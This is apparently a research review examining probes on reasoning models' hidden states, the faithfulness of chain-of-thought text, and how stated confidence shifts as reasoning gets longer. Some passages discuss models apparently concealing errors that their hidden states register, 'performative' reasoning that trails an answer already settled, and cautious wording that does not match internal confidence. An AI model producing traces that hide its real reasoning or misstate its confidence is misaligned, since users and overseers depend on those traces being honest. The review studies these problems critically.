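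Chen, Hu and Hong (2026), in *Deep Hidden Cognition Facilitates Reliable Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, used training data that address this problem better. Each example contains a question, the reasoning so far and one further step, which is either true or false. In one pair, about whether coral is an animal or a plant, the true step describes how coral polyps catch plankton, and the false one describes them as performing photosynthesis. Both steps continue the same reasoning, so the difficulty of the question can't be used to tell them apart.

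Chen and colleagues trained a separate probe on each attention head, one of several attention units in a layer, and the best probes classified up to 85% of the steps correctly. Selecting the best of many hundreds of heads somewhat overstates their accuracy. False steps can also sound less plausible than true ones, so the probes may be detecting plausibility rather than truth. Still, this result is stronger evidence that the hidden states register whether a particular step is true than an AUROC across problems would be.

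### Is the mistake missing from the text?

Yuan and colleagues make the stronger claim that models conceal their errors. A classifier they trained on the text of the first step reached an AUROC of 0.59, compared with 0.79 for the probe on the hidden state. They call this 0.20 difference the concealment gap.

The classifier uses TF-IDF, a method that counts words and gives more weight to rare ones. It ignores word order and can't do arithmetic, so it would miss most mathematical mistakes, even ones obvious to a person. In one of the paper's examples, a farmer has 52 cows that each give 5 litres of milk a day, and the model must calculate how much he collects in a week. The model correctly gets 260 litres a day, then multiplies by 30 instead of 7. The probe's error score is 0.932 and the model's stated confidence is 5 out of 5, but anyone who reads the solution can see the mistake.

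A fairer test would give the text to another capable language model and ask it to predict whether the answer is right. Yuan and colleagues include in their appendix a prompt for using GPT-4o-mini as an external verifier, but they do not report how well it detected errors. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) also recommends a comparison with a classifier that uses only features of the question, which it says most work on probing omits. If such a classifier did as well as the first-step probe, the hidden states would only be reflecting the question.

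Reasoning text can nonetheless be a poor guide to a model's decision. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) gave eight models factual questions along with a document that contradicted the right answer. The models sometimes accepted the document's claim under one prompt and rejected it under another. In 71 such cases, the study compared the two reasoning traces after removing phrases such as "the document says". Their similarity averaged 0.784, compared with 0.817 when the model reached the same decision both times and 0.140 for traces about different questions.

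Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, had to decide whether Tsutomu Seki is a politician. In both reasoning traces, it wrote that he is a Japanese astronomer who co-discovered a comet in 1965 and teaches guitar. It then partly accepted the false claim in one trace and rejected it in the other. GPT-4o was the only model whose reasoning reliably changed along with its decision.

The text reveals more than the similarity scores suggest. The scores compare vector representations of the texts, which mostly capture the topic, so two texts about the same person will score high even if one says he is a politician and the other says he isn't. The study also did not look at hidden states, so it can't show whether they contained a better account of the decision. The models rated their confidence after reasoning but before their final answer. On obscure facts, these ratings were slightly higher when the model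 had answered correctly before it saw the document, but the correlation was weak ($r = 0.134$, or about 2% of the variation).

### Attempts to use the signal

If a model's hidden states register its mistakes, those states might be useful for improving its answers. Yuan and colleagues tried four ways of using them and report that none gave a meaningful improvement.

| Method | Accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B | Accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B |
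|---|---|---|
| Steer away from the probe's error direction | 53% before, 47–56% after | 60% before, 60–64% after |
| Pick the solution with the lowest error score out of 12 | 62% (random choice 56%, majority vote 75%) | 70% (random choice 72%, majority vote 75%) |
| Have the model revise its solution and let the probe choose between the two | 60% before and after | 70% before and after |
| Blend in hidden states from a correct solution in equal parts | 65% before, 0% after | 33% before, 7% after |

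They conclude that the signal is "diagnostic, not causal", meaning that it can detect errors but not correct them. The experiments support this less clearly than the phrase suggests, because they fail for different reasons.

A probe can pick the best of 12 solutions if it detects which are correct, even if the signal it reads has no causal role. Such a probe could have succeeded on most problems, since at least one of the 12 solutions was correct on 88% of problems for the smaller model and 91% for the larger. The probe failed because it did not distinguish correct from incorrect solutions to the same problem, as expected if it mainly detects difficulty. Steering against the probe's direction may do little for the same reason, since changing the model's representation of a problem's difficulty does not make the problem easier.

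Revision also failed because these models could rarely fix their mistakes. Even when the researchers requested revisions only for answers that were actually wrong, accuracy rose by just one point, so perfect error detection would have helped very little.

In the blending experiment, the researchers mixed hidden states from one text into the generation of another. A hidden state also represents the current word, the position in the solution and the numbers in use, so mixing two of them can disrupt everything the model is doing. The collapse therefore does not show whether the error signal itself has an effect. Subtracting only the error direction, a narrower intervention, raised the 7B model's accuracy from 33% to 47% on the same problems. The published percentages would fit a sample of 15, so the gain may be only two more correct answers.

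Chen and colleagues had more success with selection. Their method generates several candidates for each reasoning step and chooses the one with the highest score. The score combines the model's own probability with the output of a predictor based on the most informative attention heads. The table gives average accuracy over five text datasets.

| Model | One chain of thought | Majority vote | Guided by the predictor |
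|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 49.6% | 52.7% | 53.3% |
| LLaMA2-13B | 57.2% | 57.2% | 58.7% |
| LLaMA2-70B | 68.2% | 70.6% | 71.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 75.3% | 76.7% | 77.6% |

The gains over a majority vote were 0.6 to 1.5 points. On grade-school mathematics, the reasoning model scored slightly lower with the guided search than with a single chain of thought (84.0% against 85.3%). But choosing candidates at random did clearly worse than choosing them with the predictor, so the predictor does help. The different training data may explain why selection worked here and not for Yuan and colleagues. Chen and colleagues trained their predictor to separate true and false steps on the same question, which is close to what selection requires.

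In one case, an internal error signal clearly affects whether a model checks its work, rather than only reflecting its errors. Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, trained a model on CountDown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. Disabling as few as three attention heads stopped the model from verifying its solutions. They found similar components in a general DeepSeek-R1 model. However, CountDown solutions are much easier to check than most mathematical reasoning.

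### When the answer forms

How early a hidden state could register an error depends on when the model arrives at its answer. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied this timing in two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS (120 billion). They used questions from MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of MMLU, and GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. At each point in a trace, they tried to predict the model's final choice in three ways. They applied a probe to the hidden states, made the model answer immediately, and had Gemini 2.5 Flash judge whether the text so far indicated an answer.

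On MMLU-Redux, the first two methods were accurate from the start, but the text revealed the answer only later. Boppana and colleagues call this kind of reasoning performative. In one example, a question about the term "New World Order", the probe assigned a probability of more than 90% to the model's eventual answer before the model had written anything. The model then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times.

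The measure was the difference between how fast the probe and the text reader improved over a trace. A difference near zero means the text reveals the answer about as fast as the hidden states do. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. GPT-OSS varied less between the two benchmarks, at 0.435 and 0.227, respectively. Smaller models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 had less of the answer available at the start, even on MMLU-Redux.

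The term "performative" may overstate what the experiment shows. The text reader was told to withhold a prediction until the text supported one, so it was bound to lag behind a probe that can use the model's first guess. On questions that mostly test recall, that guess is usually also the final answer. The probe also predicts which answer the model will give, whether or not it is right, so a settled prediction is a sign that the model has committed to an answer, not that the answer is correct.

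The researchers also looked at inflection points, where the model backtracks, reconsiders or has a sudden realisation. These occurred 0.020 times per step in 215 DeepSeek-R1 traces where the probe's confidence never dropped below 90%, and 0.045 times per step in 307 others. The confident traces still had inflection points at about half the rate of the others, so the abstract overstates the difference when it says they occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in belief.

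The timing did not match reliably either. On MMLU-Redux, DeepSeek-R1 reconsidered about twice as often in the ten steps after a large change in the probe's prediction as at other times. This did not hold on GPQA-Diamond, and in GPT-OSS the inflection points tended to come before the change. The results also depended heavily on the chosen window and threshold. A phrase such as "wait" is therefore some evidence that the model is uncertain about a question, but it doesn't reliably mark when the model's answer changes.

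In *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026) reached a seemingly opposite conclusion. They gave small arithmetic problems, such as A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3, to nine models with 3 to 34 billion parameters, and trained linear probes to read each variable's value at every token and layer. Before the chain of thought began, the probes identified the final answer in only 18–26% of cases, compared with about 10% for guessing among ten digits. During the chain, their accuracy rose to 93–100%.

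They then replaced hidden states with those from a different problem. Doing this in the chain of thought could change Qwen2.5-7B's final answer to that of the other problem, while doing it in the problem statement had little effect. The model was therefore not writing a justification for an answer it had already worked out.

The two studies are compatible, because a model can often recall the answer to an MMLU question but has to calculate a value such as A. DeepSeek-R1's results on GPQA-Diamond are more like the arithmetic results, since its hidden states and text revealed the answer at about the same rate. The forum post *Exploring belief states in LLM chains of thought* also reports that probes detect the answer late on harder questions. In Gemma 3 27B, linear probes could not predict the right answer to two-choice MMLU-Pro questions until the last 40 tokens of chains that averaged 260.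 The type of probe may partly explain this, because Boppana and colleagues found that linear probes on single tokens stayed near chance in their traces too, while probes that combined information from many tokens succeeded.

When a problem has to be calculated, the hidden states cannot register that an answer is wrong before the model has produced it. An early signal on mathematics problems, like the one Yuan and colleagues found after the first step, can therefore only estimate the chance of failure. Hidden states later in the trace may contain more specific information. When Llama 3.2 3B made mistakes in Kudo and colleagues' experiment, a probe could often read the correct value at an earlier token, before the model wrote a wrong one. Kudo and colleagues do not know why the model then failed to use the correct value.

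## How stated confidence changes as reasoning gets longer

In practice, most users have to rely on the confidence a model states. Developers often let users set how much a reasoning model reasons before it answers, so it matters whether longer reasoning makes that confidence more or less reliable. In published experiments, stated confidence usually matches accuracy better in reasoning models than in ordinary models, but longer reasoning can raise a reasoning model's confidence in answers that stay wrong.

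### Reasoning models compared with ordinary models

*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared six reasoning models with non-reasoning models from the same four families, all with about 32 billion parameters. The models answered 1,000 questions from each of six sets, which were the trivia sets TriviaQA and NonambigQA and the mathematical and non-mathematical parts of two harder multiple-choice benchmarks, MMLU-Pro and SuperGPQA. Each model solved the question, reasoned about how sure it was, and chose one of ten probability ranges to express its confidence. In 33 of 36 comparisons, the reasoning model did better on every calibration measure, including ECE, Brier score and AUROC.

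The comparison is cleanest on trivia questions, because reasoning hardly changes a model's accuracy on them. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B answered 72.7% of the TriviaQA questions correctly and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct 71.8%, but ECE was 0.042 for the reasoning model and 0.129 for the ordinary one. AUROC differed much less, at 0.782 and 0.769. Qwen2.5 chose the ranges around 85% and 95% for more than four in five answers, while R1-Distill used more of the scale, though it seldom went below 55%. The gain in this pair is mostly in the overall level of confidence, which a rescaling fitted on past answers might also correct. GLM-Z1 had a clearer advantage over GLM-4 in ranking correct answers above wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.777 compared with 0.675.

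In the three exceptions, the ordinary model had the higher AUROC on multiple-choice questions. Yoon and colleagues explain that these models tended to state 95% confidence when the answer they had worked out was among the options, and 85% when it was missing and they had to pick the closest one. This raised their AUROC, but their Brier scores were worse in all three cases.

Reasoning models differ from ordinary ones in their training as well as their traces, but two further results suggest that the traces matter. Qwen3-32B uses the same weights with its reasoning mode on or off, and its confidence ratings were much better calibrated with the mode on. Yoon and colleagues also gave three ordinary models three examples of long, self-questioning traces and had them reason in the same way. Qwen2.5's accuracy on TriviaQA stayed at 70.9%, while its ECE fell from 0.135 to 0.091 and its AUROC rose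 from 0.714 to 0.784. For GLM-4, ECE fell from 0.150 to 0.029 and AUROC rose from 0.631 to 0.796.

Guan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence*, found a similar improvement on problems with several solutions. The overconfidence in the title refers to short chains of thought. They asked models to list every valid answer to a problem, such as every timetable without clashes between courses, teachers and rooms, and then rate their confidence from 0 to 100. They compared the rating with recall, the share of valid solutions the model found. They tested three pairs: Qwen3-8B with and without its reasoning mode, DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3, and o4-mini and GPT-4o-mini.

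On the timetables, expected calibration error was above 0.78 for all three models that reasoned briefly. In every pair, it was lower for the model that reasoned at length, below 0.10 for o4-mini but still above 0.56 for the two models with published weights. As the problems became harder, the models that reasoned at length lowered their confidence ratings, while the others stayed confident even as their recall dropped sharply. When long traces were interrupted at set points, recall was higher and confidence was lower after more rounds of reflection.

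These ECE values may overstate the problem. If a model lists only two of twenty valid timetables, a high confidence rating is wrong only if it means that the list is complete. But this ambiguity doesn't explain the whole gap. In one test of Qwen3-8B with long reasoning, the model found 10% of the valid timetables, and only 55% of those it listed were valid. Its ECE of 0.77 implies an average rating of about 87%, which is too high even if the ratings refer only to the validity of the listed timetables.

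### What in the trace improves the rating

If reasoning improves the confidence rating, calibration should get better as the trace gets longer. Yoon and colleagues tested this by cutting traces at every tenth of their length and making the model answer and rate its confidence at each cut. They used the two trivia sets, where stopping the reasoning early changes accuracy little. The reasoning models' calibration improved steadily in nearly every case. The ordinary models' calibration showed no consistent trend, and their Brier scores on NonambigQA were best with no reasoning at all, so generating more text is not enough to improve calibration.

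To find out which parts of the text help, Yoon and colleagues removed parts of R1-Distill-Qwen-32B's traces and had the model answer and rate its confidence again. In one test, they cut the passage in which the model reasons about its own confidence. In another, they had GPT-4.1 rewrite the traces without expressions of doubt such as "I think" and "maybe". In a third, GPT-4.1 kept only the steps that directly support the final answer, which removed backtracking and the exploration of alternatives.

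| Trace given to the model | ECE, TriviaQA | AUROC, TriviaQA | ECE, NonambigQA | AUROC, NonambigQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.042 | 0.782 | 0.195 | 0.749 |
| Without reasoning about confidence | 0.063 | 0.763 | 0.187 | 0.718 |
| Without expressions of doubt | 0.109 | 0.837 | 0.262 | 0.784 |
| Without backtracking and alternatives | 0.161 | 0.734 | 0.341 | 0.728 |
| No trace | 0.150 | 0.689 | 0.359 | 0.618 |

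Yoon and colleagues conclude that backtracking and exploring alternatives matter most. The evidence is strong for ECE, since a trace without these passages brought almost no improvement over having no trace. It is weaker for ranking, because a trace without them kept about half of the AUROC gain on TriviaQA and more than four fifths of it on NonambigQA. After a one-sided argument, the model's confidence apparently still separates right answers from wrong ones fairly well, but is too high for all of them.

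Removing expressions of doubt also raised ECE, but it improved the ranking. On TriviaQA, the model then rated almost every answer either 95% or 65%, and the answers rated 95% were usually right while those rated 65% were usually wrong. Words such as "maybe" therefore seem to lower the ratings without helping the model identify its mistakes.

The model would not have produced the rewritten traces itself. When GPT-4.1 deletes every alternative the model considered, it removes the evidence against the answer, and any careful reader of the remaining text would be more confident. The experiment shows that the rating depends on what the trace contains, which the work on Magistral left open. But a trace that simply listed the competing answers might have the same effect, so the experiment does not show that backtracking itself improves self-assessment.

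### Giving the same model more time

Yoon and colleagues also made reasoning models continue past their normal stopping point by adding "Wait," to the end of the trace. This did not reliably improve calibration further. They suggest that the quality of the reasoning matters more than its quantity.

In *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on five benchmarks, using the models' own settings for low, medium and high reasoning effort. The effect on calibration varied by benchmark, although the abstract states that reasoning models become more overconfident with deeper reasoning. Averaged over the benchmarks, more effort improved both accuracy and calibration. On the science questions of GPQA, accuracy rose by 10.8% between low and high effort, and expected calibration error (ECE) fell by 5.5%. On StrategyQA, neither changed much. On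 SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, accuracy rose slightly and ECE rose much more.

If the models were overconfident at every level of confidence on GPQA, ECE equals average confidence minus accuracy. Assuming the two figures are percentage points, average confidence must then have risen by about 5 points. Calibration still improved because accuracy rose faster than confidence. Confidence probably rose on SimpleQA too, but accuracy did not rise as much, so calibration worsened.

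Differences between the five benchmarks fit this account. ECE was higher where accuracy was lower, with a correlation close to −1 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, and −0.69 for Claude. A model that gave every answer the same high rating would produce a correlation of −1. For such a model, ECE mostly measures how many questions it gets wrong, so reasoning can improve calibration by raising accuracy, without making the ratings more informative.

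The clearest evidence of harm comes from questions that a model answered wrongly at all three effort levels. Between low and high effort, ECE on these questions rose by 7 percentage points for o3-mini and 2 for Claude. Accuracy on these questions is zero, so ECE equals average confidence, and any increase counts as harm. Overall ECE can fall even when this happens. Suppose a model gets 50 of 100 questions right at low effort and rates every answer 0.70. At high effort it gets 20 more right and rates every answer 0.77. Its overall ECE falls from 0.20 to 0.07, but on the 30 questions it never solves, ECE rises from 0.70 to 0.77.

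This makes it hard to generalize the finding to all longer reasoning, but the finding still matters to users. Someone who raises the effort setting on a question the model can't answer still gets a wrong answer, now stated with more confidence. Judging whether the ratings became less useful would also require knowing how much confidence rose on the questions the model got right. If it rose by the same amount on those, the ranking of answers by confidence would be unchanged.

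*Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, 2025) reports that small amounts of reasoning harm calibration. The researchers gave Gemini 2.5 Flash 300 statements from Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) reports, in which experts rate their confidence in many findings. With these ratings hidden, the model had to say whether the experts had assigned low, medium, high or very high confidence. The researchers varied its thinking budget from 0 to 24,576 tokens.

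Accuracy rose from 41.7% without reasoning to 45.0% with a budget of 192 tokens, fell to 35.7% at 768 tokens and returned to 41.7% with the largest budget. To measure overconfidence, the researchers converted the labels to numbers from 0 to 3 and compared the model's average with the experts'. Overconfidence grew from 6% without reasoning to 21.3% at 384 tokens. On a second set, in which the model guessed how strongly the International Agency for Research on Cancer links a substance or exposure to cancer, overconfidence grew from 15.6% to 35.6% at 320 tokens.

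With 300 statements, each accuracy figure has a standard error of almost three points, so the early gain could be chance, but the rise in the average label is large and appears in both domains. However, the labels are Gemini's estimates of how certain experts are, and it did not rate its confidence in its own answers. A model could choose "very high" too often while having little confidence in those choices, so the study is only indirect evidence about calibration in the usual sense. When Gemini could search the web, its accuracy on the IPCC statements rose to 88.3%, which suggests that it mainly lacked the relevant facts. The study is good evidence that reasoning without those facts makes claims look better established than they are.

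### The hypothesis lock-in model

Why would confidence rise when the answer stays wrong? Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, propose that a model commits to an answer early and then argues for it. Their "hypothesis lock-in" model has three stages. The model first draws an initial hypothesis $h_0$, in practice through the opening tokens of its reasoning. It then writes each further token $R_t$ given the question $q$, the hypothesis and the text so far:

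$$h_0 \sim P(\cdot \mid q), \qquad R_t \sim P(\cdot \mid q, h_0, R_1, \dots, R_{t-1})$$

Because the context already favours the hypothesis, the model becomes more likely to continue with text that supports it and less likely to contradict it. In the last stage, the model bases its answer and confidence rating on everything it has written.

The argument also has to assume that the confidence rating rises with the share of the text that supports the hypothesis, and that the answer's correctness depends only on whether the initial hypothesis was right. Under these assumptions, longer reasoning raises confidence without changing accuracy. Hiremath and Hiremath expect calibration to improve at first, as brief reasoning fixes superficial errors, and to worsen after some critical length. They propose a stopping rule, CABStop, to halt reasoning when confidence and accuracy begin to diverge.

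Their experiment does not show this pattern. They gave Llama-3.1-8B 47 trick questions, such as whether all C are A if all A are B and all B are C. They used four prompts to request a direct answer, two or three sentences of reasoning, a step-by-step solution, or a full exploration with checks. In a follow-up message, they asked the model to rate its confidence from 0 to 1. Average confidence in the table is the published accuracy plus the published gap between confidence and accuracy.

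| Reasoning | Accuracy | Average confidence | Gap | Published ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.461 | 0.954 | 0.493 | 0.044 |
| Light | 0.732 | 0.981 | 0.249 | 0.104 |
| Medium | 0.653 | 0.989 | 0.336 | 0.050 |
| Heavy | 0.739 | 0.984 | 0.245 | 0.015 |

The published ECE values cannot be right if the other columns are. Errors in opposite directions can cancel out in the overall gap but not in ECE, so

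$$\text{ECE} \geq \bigl|\text{average confidence} - \text{accuracy}\bigr|$$

With heavy reasoning, for example, expected calibration error (ECE) must be at least 0.245. The claim that light reasoning gives the worst calibration relies on these ECE values. Even if these values are correct, they rise and then fall as reasoning increases, while the theory predicts that they fall and then rise.

The gap between stated confidence and accuracy is a better measure, and it halved between no reasoning and heavy reasoning. Confidence was near its maximum throughout and rose by only 3 points, while accuracy rose by 28. The gap widened, as predicted, only between light and medium reasoning, where accuracy fell by 8 points and confidence barely changed. The researchers estimate that each prompt yielded about 40 to 50 usable responses, so chance could easily produce a difference of this size.

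Hiremath and Hiremath admit most of the study's other weaknesses. Only 42% of responses contained both a readable answer and a readable rating. Models may be more likely to hedge in words when their confidence is low, which would leave too many confident responses in the data. They tested the larger Llama-3.3-70B only without reasoning. They also describe their propositions as stylised, because real models can change their answers partway through reasoning.

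Other work better supports the idea of early commitment. Boppana and colleagues found that, on recall questions, a model's hidden states often contain its final choice from the start. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) reports that, in Qwen 2.5 on grade-school mathematics, measured uncertainty fell similarly over right and wrong traces. The two kinds of trace still differed enough in places that the whole uncertainty profile predicted correctness.

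One result does not fit a pure form of lock-in. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) ran Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B with reasoning mode on and off and measured how often two independent wrong answers to the same problem were identical. Reasoning made identical wrong answers more common for both models on all five benchmarks, raising the share from 38% to 51% for the 8B model on competition mathematics. The increase also appeared when Althoubi used only problems on which the model made at least two errors in both modes.

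Traces that begin differently seem to end in the same mistake more often than they would if each trace only defended its initial guess. Reasoning may therefore lead a model to a plausible wrong answer as well as entrench one it started with. In either case, the text would contain little to lower the model's confidence in its conclusion.

### Why the results differ

Some of the disagreement arises because studies use "longer" in different senses. When researchers compare different questions, long traces tend to come with low confidence. Cacioli found this in a small reasoning model, and Guan and colleagues report a strong negative correlation on their multi-solution problems. Question difficulty can explain this pattern, so it is weak evidence of how extra reasoning affects the stated confidence in any one answer. Mei and colleagues avoided this problem by varying the effort setting on the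 same questions, and found that confidence rose with effort.

The effect of longer reasoning also depends on how the model reasons to begin with. An ordinary model that writes a short, direct argument seldom mentions evidence against its answer. Training or prompting it to consider alternatives adds such evidence to the text, and its confidence ratings come down from the top of the scale. A reasoning model already considers alternatives at low effort. More effort may add further alternatives, but it may also add repeated checks that confirm the same answer. This would explain why Yoon and colleagues found a large gain from switching reasoning on and none from forcing it to continue. No experiment has yet directly compared the effects of adding alternatives and adding repeated checks.

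The share of answers the models knew can explain why reasoning helped on TriviaQA but more effort hurt on SimpleQA. The models in Yoon and colleagues' study knew roughly 70% to 80% of the TriviaQA answers, so reasoning could help them separate the answers they remembered well from those they remembered badly. SimpleQA contains many questions that models cannot answer. Reasoning cannot supply a missing fact, so extra text can change only the confidence, and the same applies to the IPCC labels.

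Researchers also ask for the rating at different points. Yoon and colleagues had models assess their confidence inside the trace, and forced three of them to do so because they rarely did it unprompted. Hiremath and Hiremath asked in a separate message afterwards. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) shows that the wording of the request also affects the ratings. In some of its tests, a model rated the answer in a second pass, after reading a finished trace, and the quality of the ratings varied with the instructions even though the traces were identical.

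Mei and colleagues found the same sensitivity when they gave a reasoning trace to a fresh copy of the model. When they neutrally asked the copy for a new confidence rating, average ECE rose slightly. When they asked it to look for flaws, average ECE fell on most benchmarks. The improvement came from o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet became more overconfident and gave almost twice as many ratings between 90% and 95%. A finding about longer reasoning from one model and one prompt may therefore not hold for other models or prompts.

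None of these experiments covers the strongest models of 2026. Kale's more recent measurements on GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 compare ratings before and after an answer, but do not vary the length of the reasoning. Yoon and colleagues found that the advantage of reasoning models over ordinary ones grew with model size, which is encouraging, but their main comparisons stop at 32 billion parameters.

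### Whether the wording of a trace matches internal confidence

A reader of a reasoning trace gets an impression of confidence well before any number appears, from phrases such as "clearly" or "I'm not sure". Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, tested whether this wording matches the model's internal confidence. They divided each trace into steps and had Gemini 2.5 Flash score how decisive each step sounds, from 0 to 1. For a step $s_i$ with decisiveness $D$ and internal confidence $C$, they define faithfulness as

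$$F(s_i) = 1 - |D(s_i) - C(s_i)|$$

A model can be faithful in this sense and still be wrong most of the time, as long as it is also confident internally.

Internal confidence has no agreed measure, so they used three. DeepConf, the method of *Deep Think with Confidence*, uses the probabilities of the $k$ most likely tokens at each position:

$$C_{\text{token}} = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \log P(j)$$

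When one token takes nearly all the probability, the others have very low log probabilities, so the value is high. Gani and colleagues average it over a step, divide by 8 and cap the result at 1. The second measure, recurrent confidence chain (RCC), also starts from token probabilities but uses hidden states to weigh how relevant the previous step is to the current one. It then blends the resulting score $q_i$ with the confidence carried over from earlier steps, so that early doubts continue to count:

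$$p_i = \delta q_i + (1 - \delta)\, p_{i-1}$$

For the third measure, the researchers restarted the model ten times from the text before a step and counted how many continuations agreed with the original step. Fixing the earlier text lets them compare one step at a time, since two complete traces for the same question may have no steps in common. To limit computation, they sampled at most 20 steps per trace.

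The study covers seven models, ranging from 7 billion parameters to DeepSeek-R1's 671 billion, and five datasets of competition mathematics, expert-level questions, law and puzzle-like stories. The most complete results are for an 8B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and for QwQ-32B. For these two models, the table gives the average faithfulness over the five datasets, where 1 is a perfect match, and the rank correlation between decisiveness and internal confidence across steps.

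| Measure of internal confidence | Faithfulness, distilled 8B | Faithfulness, QwQ-32B | Correlation with decisiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepConf | 0.784 | 0.759 | 0.445 |
| RCC | 0.771 | 0.734 | 0.210 |
| Agreement of restarted steps | 0.660 | 0.674 | 0.163 |

The correlations are more informative than the faithfulness scores, because a model can score near 0.78 without adjusting its language at all. If internal confidence varies evenly between 0.7 and 0.9 and every step is worded with a decisiveness of 0.8, average faithfulness is 0.95. The DeepConf scores also depend on the choice of 8 as a divisor, while rank correlations do not, except where the cap applies. The correlations show that wording follows token probabilities moderately well and the other two measures only weakly. Part of the link with token probabilities may come from the wording itself, because many different words can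 follow a hesitant phrase.

Faithfulness rose towards the end of the trace in QwQ-32B but fell slightly in the distilled 8B model. Prompts that had made ordinary models' language more faithful, including one describing the model as having good insight into its own confidence, made almost no difference.

To isolate the effect of reasoning training, Gani and colleagues compared two instruction-tuned models with versions of the same base models that other researchers had trained on long reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1. The table shows the change on SuperGPQA from the instruction-tuned version to the reasoning version. RCC is the measure of internal confidence.

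| Model | Median length in tokens | Decisiveness | Internal confidence | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 800 → 7,300 | 0.804 → 0.463 | 0.841 → 0.888 | 0.821 → 0.529 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 800 → 8,100 | 0.959 → 0.584 | 0.911 → 0.925 | 0.884 → 0.642 |

After reasoning training, both models sounded far less sure, but their internal confidence did not fall. Gani and colleagues conclude that the training taught the models to sound cautious without making them less certain. If models learn to express doubt as a matter of style, and their ratings respond to those expressions in the trace, part of the calibration improvement that Yoon and colleagues found could come from a general lowering of ratings that used to be too high. Consistent with this, removing the expressions of doubt worsened ECE but improved the ranking.

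This loss of faithfulness does not necessarily hurt users, however. Internal confidence was far above accuracy on these questions, so more cautious language may be closer to the truth. On SuperGPQA, the distilled 8B model answered 40% of questions correctly, while its average internal confidence was between 0.66 and 0.84, depending on the measure. The comparison of reasoning training did not include accuracy, so it cannot show whether the more hesitant wording was also better calibrated.

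### Trace length as a signal of uncertainty

Even if a model's confidence ratings are poor, the length of its trace can help identify mistakes. *U-Space* (2026) compared right and wrong answers from three models on four benchmarks. On all four, the median trace for wrong answers was longer, at 1.33 to 4.79 times the length of the median trace for right answers. The lengths overlapped considerably, so a long trace is weak evidence that any single answer is wrong.

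Anyone who can count tokens can use trace length as a confidence signal, without access to probabilities or hidden states and without a second run. Althoubi reports that Devic and colleagues found that trace length separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.79 in reasoning models and 0.56 to 0.60 in the corresponding base models. They concluded that reasoning training makes length informative. A reasoning model can continue until it has settled on an answer, while a model without such training may write explanations of similar length regardless of difficulty.

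Althoubi reproduced their figures on multiple-choice questions but disputes the explanation. On open-ended mathematics, length was no more informative with Qwen3's reasoning mode on than with it off. Althoubi attributes the difference between the two kinds of questions to the format of the answers. The strongest result in the study, an AUROC of 0.965 on one benchmark, came from a model without reasoning training. Switching Qwen3's reasoning mode on and off is a better test of the reasoning text than comparing separately trained models, but it cannot rule out an effect of training, because both modes use the same reasoning-trained weights.

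As with many probes, length may reflect only how hard a question is. It can also distort other signals. *U-Space* reports that when traces were lengthened without adding information that should affect certainty, different uncertainty estimates moved in opposite directions. The paper attributes this to how each estimate combines the values of individual tokens. For instance, a sum of uncertainties grows with every token, while an average can fall if the added text is easy to predict.

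## How to test whether reasoning text causes the distortion

Asking a model to reason for longer changes the prompt as well as the reasoning text, and the model may also give a different answer or solve problems it used to fail. Any of these changes can shift a confidence signal. Researchers can attribute the shift to the reasoning text only if they hold the other factors constant.

### What to hold constant

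A test needs to use the same questions with and without reasoning, but this is not enough, because reasoning can change which questions the model gets wrong. *Read Your Own Mind* controlled how many tokens DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B could use on each of 270 questions before giving an answer and a confidence percentage. Between no reasoning and a few hundred tokens, the AUROC of its confidence ratings rose from 0.56 to 0.80, but accuracy also rose from 41% to 63%, so the two AUROC values describe different sets of mistakes. Questions that test factual recall give a fairer comparison, because about 220 tokens of reasoning hardly changed accuracy on them (51% to 53%), while AUROC rose from 0.66 to 0.84. The model may still have got different questions wrong.

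Researchers can avoid this problem by attaching the same answer to a question with and without its trace, and asking for a rating each time. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* uses a fixed-answer design for multiple-choice questions, presenting every option in turn as the answer. Each question then has both right and wrong answers, so a rating based only on the question's difficulty would not distinguish them. To apply the same control to reasoning, researchers need several traces per question, some ending in the right answer and some in a wrong one, as in Yuan and colleagues' comparison within problems. They can't paste a different answer under an existing trace, because the trace would contradict it.

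Comparisons of directions in hidden states must use the same layer, token and method. In *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) trained a model with only 3 million parameters on an arithmetic puzzle, then searched it for correctness directions using probes, differences of means, and vectors optimised to make a right answer more likely. Outside the attention heads, the optimised vectors were little more similar to the other two kinds than random vectors would be. Even at the attention heads, the difference-of-means directions for "the target is still reachable" and "the final answer is right" were typically about 60° apart.

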